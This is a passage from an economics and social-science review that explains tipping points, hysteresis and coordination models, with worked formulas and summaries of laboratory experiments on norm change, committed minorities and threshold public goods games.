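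By the same argument, no one with an estimate below 0.09 cooperates. Once people know this about one another, the limit rises to 0.16, then to 0.22, and eventually to 0.5. Similarly, people with estimates above 1 cooperate whatever others do, and the limit above which everyone cooperates falls to 0.91, 0.84, 0.78 and eventually 0.5. Smaller errors make the steps smaller, but both limits still reach 0.5.

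A short calculation gives this point for any benefit. Suppose that everyone cooperates if their estimate is above some switch point, and consider a person whose estimate is exactly there. The others who cooperate are those with higher estimates. This person has no idea how their own estimate ranks among the others, so every adoption share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The expected benefit is therefore b times the average height of g(x) over all shares, and the person is indifferent when

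s = θ − b × (average of g).

For the smooth benefit g(x) = x, the average is one half, so the switch comes at

s = θ − b/2.

If the benefit starts at a payoff threshold x*, it is present at a fraction 1 − x* of the equally likely shares, so the switch comes at

s = θ − b(1 − x*).

With θ = 1, b = 0.5 and x* = 0.3, this is 0.65. If the outcome depended on the population's history, the same population would jump to high adoption at 1.00 and collapse to low adoption at 0.50.

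The transition stays sharp when people estimate s with small errors. With errors of 0.05, adoption rises from 10% to 90% as s goes from 0.586 to 0.714, and with errors of 0.01, as s goes from 0.637 to 0.663. Hysteresis disappears, because each choice depends on the person's estimate of s and not on past adoption. Differences in costs need not move the switch. If costs are normally distributed with μ = 1 and σ = 0.25, and b = 1, the two regimes are symmetric around s = 0.5, so the switch stays there and adoption jumps between 3% and 97%.

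People can make the same choices without going through the whole chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin point out that they need only estimate s, treat every adoption share as equally likely and take the better option. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* shows that the result does not require errors of this particular form, only that people cannot perfectly distinguish values of s that are arbitrarily close together.

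A population need not reach the better regime. In the example with a payoff threshold, everyone gains from universal cooperation when s is above 0.50, but nobody cooperates until s reaches 0.65. Morris and Shin consider whether two players could avoid this by telling each other their estimates. Honest talk can work if a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's cooperation, as with a club benefit. If a player who stays out still gains, as with a public benefit, each wants the other to cooperate whatever they do themselves. Each then has a reason to exaggerate, so fully honest talk breaks down.

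The result also depends on the information being private. Suppose s changes at random each period, and everyone knows its last value but has only a private estimate of the current one. Morris and Shin find that there is a single equilibrium only if the private errors are small compared with the change in s between periods. Otherwise the shared knowledge of the last value lets people coordinate on either regime. A subsidy whose exact size everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, therefore leaves both regimes possible.

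### Incentives that keep changing

Errors in information make people differ slightly in what they believe about s. Other small differences can have the same effect, which is the theme of Morris and Shin's paper on heterogeneity and uniqueness, mentioned earlier. In one example in *Global Games*, people live at different dates, the incentive rises with time, and each person's payoff depends partly on what people at nearby dates do. If payoffs depended only on what contemporaries do, both regimes would be possible over a long period. Because they also depend on what people at nearby dates do, everyone before one particular date stays out and everyone after it cooperates.

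*Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) applies this idea to an economy like that of Herrendorf and colleagues, where manufacturing becomes more productive as more people work in it. Everyone can see how many people work in each sector, as well as a common parameter, such as the price of oil, that constantly changes at random. People get opportunities to change sectors only at random times.

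Suppose manufacturing is never worthwhile once oil costs $1,000 a barrel. At $999, someone choosing a sector knows that the price may well pass $1,000 before their next chance to switch, and that others will then leave manufacturing, so they avoid it at $999 too. The same argument then applies at $998, and so on. A matching argument works upward from very low prices, where manufacturing is always worthwhile.

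In the example, the arguments stop at prices of $50 and $10. Between these prices, people choose whichever sector is already large enough. History therefore still matters, but optimism and pessimism cannot be self-fulfilling, because the current price and split between sectors fully determine what people do. This holds however small the random changes are.

For very small changes, Frankel and Pauzner give a formula for the dividing line. Applied to identical people and the smooth benefit, it says that a population without cooperators starts to move up at

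s = θ − b/(r + 2),

and a population of cooperators starts to move down at

s = θ − b(r + 1)/(r + 2).

Here r is the rate at which people discount the future, divided by the rate at which they get chances to switch. Suppose that θ = b = 1 and people discount the future by 10% a year. If they get a chance to switch about once a year, r is 0.1 and the two incentives are 0.52 and 0.48. If they get a chance about once in ten years, r is 1 and the incentives are 0.67 and 0.33. As r grows without limit, the incentives approach 1 and 0, the values for people who look only at current adoption. Hysteresis is therefore wider the less often people can switch and the more they discount the future.

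The result requires that the parameter changes often, that its changes persist, and that it can reach levels at which one choice is best whatever others do. In *Shocks and Business Cycles*, Frankel and Burdzy extend the result to seasonal changes and to changes that tend to reverse. They find that an economy can still swing between expansion and recession without any large shock.

Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that the people in their model must make complicated calculations, trust others to do the same and agree on the fine details of the economy. These are demanding assumptions for people deciding whether to share files, who may simply look at how many others share them.

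### Rare mistakes and long waits

Chance can also determine which regime a population reaches. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied populations whose members usually choose what is best given what others do, but occasionally make a mistake. Enough simultaneous mistakes can push such a population past its critical share, so it visits both regimes. As mistakes become rarer, it spends almost all its time in the regime that takes more mistakes to leave, which economists call *stochastically stable*.

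With the smooth benefit, a share (θ − s)/b of the population must make mistakes for the population to leave the low regime, and the remaining share must make mistakes for it to leave the high regime. The high regime therefore prevails when (θ − s)/b is below one half, that is, when s is above θ − b/2. This is the same switch point as in the global game. The prevailing regime is the *risk-dominant* one, meaning that its action is better for someone who expects half of the others to cooperate.

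The two approaches can disagree when the benefit starts at a payoff threshold. The critical share then equals x* at every incentive between the two tipping incentives. If x* is 30%, leaving the low regime always takes fewer mistakes than leaving the high one, so the high regime prevails as soon as it exists. The next table gives the incentives at which identical people with θ = 1 move between the regimes.

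| Benefit | History, s rising | History, s falling | Private estimates of s | Rare mistakes, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even growth, b = 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even growth, b = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Starts at 30%, b = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Starts at 70%, b = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. If people make mistakes less often when they lose more by them, as in Brock and Durlauf's model of choice, the two approaches agree again, and the switches for benefits that start at 30% and 70% come at 0.65 and 0.85. When s is just above 0.50 in the third row, a person who cooperates by mistake in the low regime loses almost 0.5, while one who stays out by mistake in the high regime loses almost nothing, so the low regime is harder to leave than it would be if all mistakes were equally likely.

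A large population may never reach its long-run behavior, because the time it takes to cross from the low to the high regime grows quickly with population size. With θ = 1, b = 1 and s = 0.61, the critical share is 39%. Everyone chooses again in each period and makes a mistake with probability 10%. A group of 10 in the low regime crosses over when at least four people cooperate by mistake in the same period, which happens about once in 78 periods. Crossing back takes at least seven mistakes in the same period, which happens about once in 110,000 periods, so the group cooperates almost all the time. A group of 20 takes about 2,400 periods to cross into the high regime, and a group of 50 takes about 42 million.

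Bouchaud shows that when identical people choose partly at random, the wait to leave the worse regime grows exponentially with N(θ − s)/b, where N is the group size. The wait therefore becomes much shorter as s approaches the tipping incentive. In the example, raising s from 0.61 to 0.81 cuts the wait for a group of 50 from 42 million periods to about 41 periods.

Bouchaud concludes that a large population in which everyone responds to everyone has no chance of reaching the better regime by itself. He suggests lowering the cost, getting people to move together, making choices noisier, or reducing the number of people who influence one another directly. So history is a better guide to adoption than the long-run theory for a city or country whose members watch the overall total, though the long-run theory may be the better guide for a group of ten.

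### Why change is slow near a tipping incentive

Adoption rises slowly when s is only just above the tipping incentive, as in the earlier example of a subsidy raised from 0.5 to 0.6. The length of this slow stretch is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance between s and the tipping incentive. In the group with μ = 1, σ = 0.25 and b = 1, it lasts about 2.26/√(s − 0.5915) periods. That is about 23 periods when s is 0.01 above the tipping incentive, 71 when it is 0.001 above, and 226 when it is 0.0001 above. A trial that stops after 20 periods could therefore end before adoption jumps.

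Below the tipping incentive, the low regime recovers from disturbances more slowly as the feedback slope rises towards 1. In the same group, an accidental increase in adoption takes about half a period to halve at s = 0.5 and about six periods at s = 0.59. This slowing could warn of a jump, unless the benefit starts at an exact payoff threshold. In that case, adoption recovers at once from disturbances right up to the jump.

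People also take time to react. In a version of Bouchaud's model, adoption closes only part of the gap to the best-response curve in each period. If s changes faster than people adjust, adoption lags behind it, and the jump appears at a higher incentive than the true tipping incentive. The lag can also make adoption differ between rising and falling incentives even when there is only one equilibrium. Measuring hysteresis therefore requires holding each incentive long enough for adoption to settle.

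### When randomness makes the outcome more predictable

Granovetter's crowds of 100 are hard to predict because a riot can stop if nobody has a particular threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that adding random behaviour makes groups near Granovetter's critical point easier to predict.

Macy and Evtushenko drew groups of 100 people with thresholds that had a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others stalled, so the standard deviation of participation between groups was 42 percentage points. They then let people deviate from their thresholds at random, about 3% of the time on average and mostly when participation was close to their threshold. Within 25 steps, every group had reached nearly full participation.

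The best-response curve explains most of this. The random element has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Combined with the spread of 12.2 in thresholds, this gives a total spread of about 15, which is above Granovetter's critical value, so the low regime no longer exists. Chance variation in a group's membership can still leave a gap in its thresholds that stalls adoption for a while, but people keep choosing again, and eventually enough of them join at the same time to get past the gap.

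The effect of random behaviour also depends on group size. In groups of 1,000, it produced full participation within 10 steps. In groups of 10, it reduced the standard deviation of the outcomes only from 27 to 21 points after 100 steps, because small groups have larger gaps between their members' thresholds and fewer people who might bridge them by accident.

Randomness made other groups less predictable. When the average threshold was somewhat higher, groups whose members followed their thresholds exactly almost always failed, because too few people were willing to start. With random behaviour, some of these groups succeeded. By the calculation above, a total spread of 15 moves the critical average threshold from 25 to about 29, so the unpredictable zone shifts as well as shrinks. Macy and Evtushenko also found that randomness never caused a group to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.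 They suggest that unexpected failures usually result from the chance mix of people in a group, while random individual behaviour usually explains unexpected successes.

### When people watch only their neighbours

In most of these models, people respond to the whole population. If they respond only to their neighbours in a network, this changes both how many initial cooperators are needed for cooperation to spread and how fast it spreads. Suppose that 1,000 people stand in a ring and each responds only to the two people beside them. Let θ = 1, b = 1 and s = 0.55, so that a person cooperates if at least 45% of those they watch do. One cooperating neighbour is then enough. If two adjacent people cooperate, each keeps the other cooperating, two more people join each period, and everyone cooperates after 499 periods. If they all responded to the whole population instead, 450 people would have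 to cooperate before the rest would join.

At s = 0.45, a person needs both neighbours to cooperate, so a cluster of cooperators shrinks from its edges. The direction of spread changes at s = 0.5, which is again θ − b/2. Morris and Shin explain that the ring and the global game give the same answer because behaviour spreads from person to person by the same steps as reasoning moves from one estimate of s to the next. *Interaction Games* shows that games with private information, local interaction and random matching share one mathematical structure. In some games the details of the network determine which behaviour spreads, just as in some global games the form of the errors determines which regime people choose.

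Morris and Shin also describe people along a line whose incentive s varies from place to place. If s is below θ − b/2 everywhere and so low in one stretch that nobody there would ever cooperate, cooperation disappears along the whole line. Likewise, if s is above θ − b/2 everywhere and so high in one stretch that everyone there cooperates regardless, cooperation spreads along the whole line. Bouchaud compares this to droplets that form in one spot and grow at their edges, and therefore suggests subsidising the cost locally.

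Local interaction also shortens the wait for a chance start, because two neighbours are far more likely to make mistakes at the same time than 450 people are. Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young found that the wait has an upper limit, whatever the network's size or shape, if the new behaviour is worth enough more than the old one and people's choices are random enough.

People who watch only a few others can appear to differ more than they do. Suppose everyone has 10 neighbours and joins if at least six of them have joined. If 30% of the population has joined, scattered at random, about 5% of people have at least six neighbours who have joined. That share rises to 38% when half the population has joined, and to 85% when 70% has. An observer who knew only the overall participation rate would infer a wide range of personal thresholds, although everyone follows the same rule.

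*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* derives the distribution of thresholds in this way, using a cascade model that Duncan Watts published in 2002. In its simulations, 56% of people are willing to act, and some of them act whatever others do. If the other willing people join once more than 20% of their neighbours have, a large cascade starts when those who always act exceed about 5% of the population. If they need more than 50% of their neighbours, no cascade occurs, whatever share of the population always acts. If everyone is willing to act, cascades also occur at the 50% threshold, but not at 80%. People who never act therefore limit how far a behaviour can spread and also separate others who would have joined.

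Networks also change what happens when some people prefer the rarer choice. In *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026), Cao, Sánchez and Zhang allow every person to have different payoffs and show that three types of player can represent them all. Conformists follow the majority of their neighbours, rebels oppose it and stubborn people never change. For example, a person who joins if at least one of their four neighbours joins behaves like a conformist with three extra stubborn neighbours who always take part.

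Cao and colleagues find that play settles if no conformist is linked to a rebel, and can oscillate if many are. A large enough sparse random network almost surely contains a conformist and a rebel who are linked only to each other. They can never both be satisfied, so the network has no equilibrium. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's large populations do settle, because their people respond to the overall share, which one person's choice barely affects. On a sparse network, each neighbour's choice keeps its full weight however large the network is. The total can still stay nearly constant while individuals keep changing. Cao and colleagues give equations that approximate this total, and these accurately predicted the level of cooperation in simulations on real social networks.

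In a variant of the model where people see each neighbour's choice only some of the time, there is at most one equilibrium, in which everyone who prefers to match their neighbours makes the same choice. This incomplete information removes the second regime, as private errors about s do in a global game.

On other networks, adoption can stay at an intermediate level even though everyone would rather match their neighbours. Neary and Newton (2017), in *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, identify a class of networks on which people who prefer different options will nearly always end up behaving differently if the network is large enough, however weak their preferences are.

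## Laboratory experiments on changing a norm or convention

Experimenters set the payoffs in a laboratory, so they can calculate the critical share before anyone plays and then check whether groups that start on either side of it end up behaving differently. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive Behavior and Coordination Failure*, did this with a game that has several equilibria, some better for every player than others. They assumed that players respond to what others did in earlier rounds, and calculated the boundary between starting points that lead to one equilibrium and those that lead to another. Groups that started only slightly apart reached different equilibria, as predicted. In the other experiments described here, a group first settles on one behaviour, and something then pushes it towards another.

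### When everyone comes to prefer the other option

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, which they call societies. Six societies had 10 members and the rest had 20. In each period, a computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, and every society settled on it. In each later period, each person had some chance of switching to prefer green, until everyone preferred it. Participants knew about this process. Two partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

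The predicted threshold follows from these payoffs. Let B be what a person gains by playing their preferred colour, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the society playing green. Suppose that the penalty is proportional to the share playing the other colour. A person who plays green meets a blue player with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), which costs p(1 − q)² on average. Playing blue costs p·q² on average. The difference is p(1 − 2q), so someone who prefers green does better by playing it when q is above

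0.5 − 0.5·B/p.

Andreoni and colleagues call this the tipping threshold, which is the critical share for the payoff b·x + s − θ with b = 2p, s = B and θ = p.

Some people will switch earlier because they expect their own example to speed up the change. A person who expects to bring it forward by γ periods has a personal threshold of

0.5 − 0.5·(1 + γ)·B/p,

and is willing to go first if this is zero or less. Andreoni and colleagues assumed that γ varies between people with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. They then predicted that societies would abandon blue when the critical share was below 35%, and that the chance of this would fall quickly to zero above 35%.

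The fall is sharp because far fewer people are willing to go first when the critical share is higher. At a critical share of 43%, B is only 0.14p, so a person will go first only if they expect this to bring the change forward by more than six periods, and practically nobody does. At 30%, B is 0.4p, and expecting to bring it forward by 1.5 periods is enough. About 31% of people expect that much, which is enough to persuade the rest.

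Six societies played under each of nine conditions:

| Condition | Critical share | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Societies of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
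| Public information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest to choose the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows, the 96% that Andreoni and colleagues report. The exception was a society that kept blue at a critical share of 23%. The plotted predictions use values of γ estimated from the experiment, but the model also did well when the researchers estimated γ from half of the conditions and predicted the rest. The fixed critical shares were 23%, 30% and 43%, so the experiment shows that the outcome changes somewhere between 30% and 43% but barely tests the 35% figure.

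The critical share was 43% in all of the last five rows, yet 16 of the 30 societies changed, so the critical share alone doesn't determine the outcome. Andreoni and colleagues explain these results by higher values of γ, which they estimated after the fact to be 345% higher with the poll and 258% higher with the public information. The poll and the public information worked best, probably because everyone learned at the same time that others wanted to change too.

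The baseline societies stayed with blue even after everyone preferred green and would have earned more by changing together. Green was also the risk-dominant choice by then, so the theory of rare mistakes predicts a switch to green in the long run, but sessions of less than 75 minutes were too short for that to happen.

The participants who set the penalty themselves could have made change easier, but they raised it over time. Andreoni and colleagues infer that these participants wanted to avoid the costs of a transition. Participants were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot from a mismatch.

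The people who moved first were more tolerant of risk and disliked conformity more than others, as measured in separate tasks. Men and women were equally likely to move first. Even in societies that changed, most early movers earned less than they would have if everyone had played blue throughout. Rewarding early movers produced a group of them in every society, but only half of the societies changed, because the reward did not encourage people who were slightly less willing to move. Instant information reduced the number of attempts at change, probably because early movers saw at once that most people were still playing blue.

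Preferences moved only from blue to green, so the experiment doesn't show whether a society that had switched to green would have kept it if the gain from switching had shrunk again.

### A committed minority

The early movers in those societies emerged by themselves, but in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) planted confederates to start the change. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly matched people saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's answers, and didn't know how large the group was. Each group soon settled on one name. The confederates then all began to use a different name and kept to it until the end.

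The confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and between 25% and 31% of the other five. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name in the last round. In every group with more, a majority adopted it, with 72% to 100% doing so where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group and everyone doing so at 31%. Two matched groups differed by one confederate, and the new name succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

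The critical share in this game is 50%, because both names pay the same and each person does best to use the name a partner is more likely to use. A committed group of 25% could still succeed because people judge by a small number of recent partners. Centola and colleagues found that about 80% of choices matched the name that was more common in the person's last 12 or so interactions.

A short calculation shows how this produces the number. Let x be the share of the whole group using the new name, and let H(x) be the chance that the new name is the more common one in a memory of 12. H(x) is about 1% when x is 20%, 10% when x is 32%, and 50% when x is 50%. If a share c of the group is committed, adoption settles where

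x = c + (1 − c)·H(x).

When the committed group c is 20% of the population, fewer than 2% of the other people use the new name at any time, and they soon switch back to the old one. At 24%, about 7% do. Above 24.2%, the low regime disappears, and adoption rises until everyone uses the new name. The simulations by Centola and colleagues give the same 24.2% for populations of 1,000 to 100,000. The 25% figure is thus the size of the committed group at which the low regime ends, which differs from the critical share.

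The tipping size depends on several features of the setting:

- **Memory.** With a memory of four names, the calculation gives 11%, and Centola and colleagues' simulations give 40% with a memory of 100. With a perfect view of the whole group it would be 50%.
- **Preference for one name.** If matching on the old name pays half as much as matching on the new one, less than 10% is enough. If it pays twice as much, the calculation gives about 43%. Centola and colleagues expect people who favour the old convention to require only a "marginally larger" minority, which can be true only of a mild preference.
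- **Network.** If each person meets only 10 others, the figure falls slightly but stays above 20%.
- **Time.** In simulations of 45 rounds, the average length of a trial, a committed group of 25% to 30% doesn't always win over everyone.

The value for a memory of four is 11.1%, the same as Ishikawa and Fontanari found for a hump-shaped distribution of personal thresholds, because the two populations have the same best-response curve.

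The largest minority that failed to change the convention was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the experiment shows only that the boundary lies somewhere between them. There were ten groups, and one person made up 3% to 5% of a group. Nobody lost anything by changing names, and the confederates, unlike most people who challenge a real norm, lost nothing by holding out. Centola and colleagues state that 25% is not a universal value.

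In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of language models play a naming game. The models settled on shared names without central direction, and committed minorities could impose a different name on the rest.

### Whom to pay when people differ

In the naming game, everyone gained equally from either convention. *Social tipping and its potentially detrimental consequences in heterogeneous populations* (Constantino, Weber and colleagues) describes an online experiment in which 1,400 people had different payoffs and some later received an incentive to change. *Social tipping our way* (Efferson, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) gives the design and results.

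People played in groups of 12, with random partners in every round. A pair that agreed on the new option earned 200 points each, and a person who chose it alone earned 100. A person who chose the old option earned their own bonus, between 52 and 184 points, plus 100 more if the partner also chose it. The new option was therefore better for a person if 200q exceeded their bonus, where q is the share of partners they expected to choose it. Every group had the same 12 personal thresholds for q, which ranged from 26% to 92%, with nine above 50%. Almost all groups settled on the old option.

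After 15 rounds, the experimenters changed the payoffs of four or eight members, who from then on earned 300 points for choosing the new option and nothing for the old one. These members were either the most willing to change or the most reluctant. Nearly all of them switched. The experimenters wanted to see what the others would do in the remaining 25 rounds.

If the four most reluctant members switch, each of the others has 4 of 11 possible partners (36%) choosing the new option, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 26%. The next person, whose threshold is 39%, then sees 5 of 11 (45%) and also switches. The chain continues until everyone has switched. If the four most willing members switch instead, the lowest remaining threshold is 58%, so nobody follows. The same calculation for eight members gives the predictions in this table.

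| Who received the incentive | Predicted response of the others | Others choosing the new option in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 most willing | nobody follows | 26% |
| 4 most reluctant | everyone follows | 80% |
| 8 most willing | nobody follows | 80% |
| 8 most reluctant | everyone follows | 97% |

The prediction fails when the eight most willing members receive the incentive. The other four had thresholds of 76% or more, and 8 of the 11 possible partners each of them had (73%) were choosing the new option. The most willing of the four would lose only about 7 points a round by switching too early. When only the four most willing members received the incentive, the next person would have lost about 43 points. A few trial switches could easily remove the smaller loss but not the larger one.

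Paying reluctant members therefore changed more people's behaviour than paying the same number of willing ones, and paying four reluctant members worked about as well as paying eight willing ones. This advantage depends on an incentive large enough to make reluctant members switch. In a further experiment, the chosen members received only 152 extra points for the new option. One of the four most reluctant was then indifferent between the options when nobody else switched, and the other three would switch only after someone else had.

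Efferson and colleagues measure *spillover*, which is 0 if as many people choose the new option as received the incentive, and 1 if everyone chooses it. When the four most reluctant people received the incentive, spillover was 0.79 with the larger amount and 0.57 with the smaller. When the four most willing received it, spillover was about 0.25 with either amount, so paying the reluctant had more effect even with the smaller incentive.

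Efferson and colleagues presented early ideas from this work to officials of the United Nations and the European Commission. Those present seemed to agree that development organisations often work with people already amenable to change. If so, these organisations may choose the people whose conversion influences others least.

A change in behaviour didn't always make the group better off. When the four most willing members received the incentive, the group stayed divided and partners often failed to match. Yet its members earned more on average than members of groups where giving the incentive to the four most reluctant had moved nearly everyone to the new option. Partners who agreed on the old option each earned 100 points plus a personal bonus, while those who agreed on the new one earned 200. Agreeing on the old option was therefore better for the nine of twelve members whose bonus was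 above 100. In the divided groups, the eight members without the incentive earned about 211 points on average if they kept to the old option, compared with the 200 they would have earned in a group that had changed completely.

The planner in the experiment thus pushes for a change that most group members would rather avoid, which is realistic only if the change benefits people outside the group. *When norm change hurts* (2024) extends the analysis to other distributions of preferences and confirms that a small intervention aimed at one part of a population can tip it more effectively than a larger one aimed elsewhere.

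### When the choice is a political symbol

In those groups, people differed in how much money each option paid them. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, kept the money the same and changed only the labels on the buttons. They ran the experiment online from late October to mid-December 2020, around the US election. Each group started with 12 people, either all Democrats or all Republicans, and the analysis covers 805 people in 68 groups.

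Partners earned 200 points each if they made the same choice and 50 if they didn't, so the critical share was 50%. Once a group had settled on one option, half of its members, chosen at random, began to earn 350 points for the other option whatever their partner did. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and the rest chose between images of a triumphant Joe Biden and a triumphant Donald Trump. Among the groups shown the images, every Democratic group settled on Biden and every Republican group on Trump, so the incentive always favoured the opposing candidate.

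| Share choosing the new option in the last round | Neutral symbols | Political images |
|---|---|---|
| Members with the incentive | 94% | 66% |
| Members without it | 76% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, most people who received no incentive followed those who did. With political images, few followed, and about a third of those offered the incentive refused it. Those who refused gave up at least 150 points per round, worth $1.50 in each of the five rounds that determined their pay.

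Those refusals can explain part of the resistance among the other members. If all six people with the incentive switch, 6 of the 11 partners anyone else might meet (55%) choose the new option, which is just enough to make switching worthwhile. If only five switch, the share is 45%, and a person who cares only about money should not switch. The images therefore needed to deter only one of the six to stop the change.

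Ehret and colleagues found that more polarised participants were less likely to switch, but only when the options were political images. Groups with these images also agreed on their first choice faster, and groups that agreed faster were more resistant later, so fast agreement may be a separate cause of resistance. The declaration of the election result on 7 November made no difference on average.

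The paper calls the link between choice and identity trivial. This is true of the payoffs but less true of the feelings involved, because a pre-test had selected one image that appealed to participants and one that repelled them. Everyone in a group supported the same party, so the experiment shows people resisting a symbol of the other side, not two camps reacting to each other. In the model's notation, the images raised everyone's personal cost θ of choosing the new option, and the incentive for six people was too small to offset the increase.

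### Raising a bonus, then cutting it

Companies can get stuck in the same way. If the slowest worker sets the speed of an assembly line, nobody gains by working harder alone. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied this with "firms" of four people who repeatedly chose how much effort to make. Effort was costly, and the lowest effort in the firm determined its output. Workers received a share of the firm's profits as a bonus. This share started low, and effort in most firms fell to the minimum. The experimenters then raised the share by different amounts, and in some firms cut it again later.

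Raising the bonus increased effort, but a large rise worked no better than a small one. When the bonus came down again, effort hardly changed. A rise had less effect the longer a firm had been stuck, though it still had some. Restarting the game with the same bonus did not increase effort.

The lasting improvement after a temporary rise in the bonus rate is hysteresis. The initial improvement is harder to explain by a tipping incentive. In this game the payoff threshold is 100%, because the bonus depends on the lowest effort, and a higher bonus rate increases the collective benefit b but not the common incentive s. Someone who works harder while the others don't gets nothing for it, however high the rate. The low regime therefore never disappears, and people who respond only to the last round's effort would never leave it.

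Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus increase acted mainly as a signal to everyone at the same time. Almost all workers raised their effort at least a little when the bonus rose, however large the increase was. If enough of them raised it a lot, the others usually followed within a few rounds. Several standard models of learning in games failed to reproduce this. Simulated workers who ignored the increase at first kept choosing low effort and brought the firm's effort back down, whereas real workers who had held back often caught up.

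The poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment similarly changed no payoffs but moved five of six societies. An incentive smaller than the tipping incentive can therefore change behaviour if people expect everyone to move when it is introduced. The same subsidy might have less effect if it were phased in or if people didn't know that others were receiving it.

Brandts and Cooper's result comes from groups of four in which everyone could see how much effort each of the others had made. Group size matters a great deal in these games. Brandts and Cooper cite earlier experiments with 14 to 16 players, in which the minimum effort fell to the lowest possible level within ten rounds in all seven sessions, while groups of two almost always reached the highest level. A higher bonus is less likely to raise the minimum in a large group, because one person who doesn't respond can keep it low.

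## Experiments on contributing to a shared good

In Brandts and Cooper's firms, one worker who held back could cancel everyone else's effort. In most experiments on shared goods, only the group's total counts, so members can make up for one another. Each participant starts with some money, the endowment, and decides privately how much of it to put into a common account. If the total reaches a target, every member receives a benefit or avoids a loss, whatever they contributed. This design is called a *threshold public goods game*. The rules also specify whether members get their money back if the group misses the target, and whether they get back any surplus above it. Some experimenters ask for a single decision, while others run about ten rounds and show the running total after each.

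In a *linear public goods game*, the experimenter multiplies the contributions and shares them equally, with no target to reach. If five people's contributions are doubled, each unit costs its contributor 1 and returns 0.4 to every member, so someone who cares only about money gives nothing, whatever the others do. In a threshold game, giving nothing is still an equilibrium, but so is any set of contributions that just reaches the target, as long as nobody pays more than the benefit is worth to them. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) summarises earlier experiments on both games. In linear games, average contributions typically start about halfway between nothing and the best level for the group, then decline. Groups in threshold games often reach the target, though higher targets lead to both larger contributions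 and more failures.

### When the loss is only likely

Santos and Pacheco's collective-risk model resembles a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran with groups of six people. Each person started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into an account for climate protection in each of ten rounds. The group had to collect €120 in total. If it succeeded, members kept whatever they had not contributed. If it failed, they got no refund and lost the rest of their money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the condition.

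A member who pays an equal share gives €20 and keeps €20. A member who gives nothing, and so makes the group fail, can expect to keep €36 if the risk is 10%, €20 if it is 50% and €4 if it is 90%. Contributing therefore leaves a member with more money only at the highest risk, and only if the others contribute too. Half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90%, one in ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Success rose with the risk, as expected, but half of the groups failed at 90% even though every member would have gained from reaching the target. The experiment tested only three levels of risk, so it doesn't show whether success drops abruptly somewhere between 50% and 90%.

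### When nobody knows the target

Barrett and Dannenberg studied groups that were unsure how much they had to contribute. They put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each group member, and every member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a target. In one condition the target was 150 chips. In the others, a computerised spinning wheel picked the target from a range centred on 150 after everyone had decided. Each student first made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of their own, then decided once how many chips to buy.

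An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip inside that range cuts the chance of the loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying it pays only if

R < 15/0.95 = 15.8.

The theory therefore predicts that a group can sustain enough contributions to be safe if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, and that selfish players will buy nothing if it is wider. Ten groups played under each condition:

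| Target | What one more chip in the range saves its buyer | Average group total | Students who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 (the last chip) | 151 | 98% | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 154 | 80% | 4 for certain, 6 with a chance of 30% to 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117 | 55% | none |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 113 | 46% | none |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77 | 18% | 1, with a chance of 7% |

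Success disappears abruptly when the range widens from 10 chips to 20. Contributions also drop sharply there, by 36 chips, but they don't fall to zero as predicted. They fall by another 36 when the range widens from 30 chips to 100. The share of students who kept their pledges declines more evenly. Counting successes makes the change look sharper than it was, because one group facing a target of 140 to 160 bought 139 chips, one too few to have any chance. No group faced a range between 10 and 20, so the experiment doesn't test the exact figure of 15.8.

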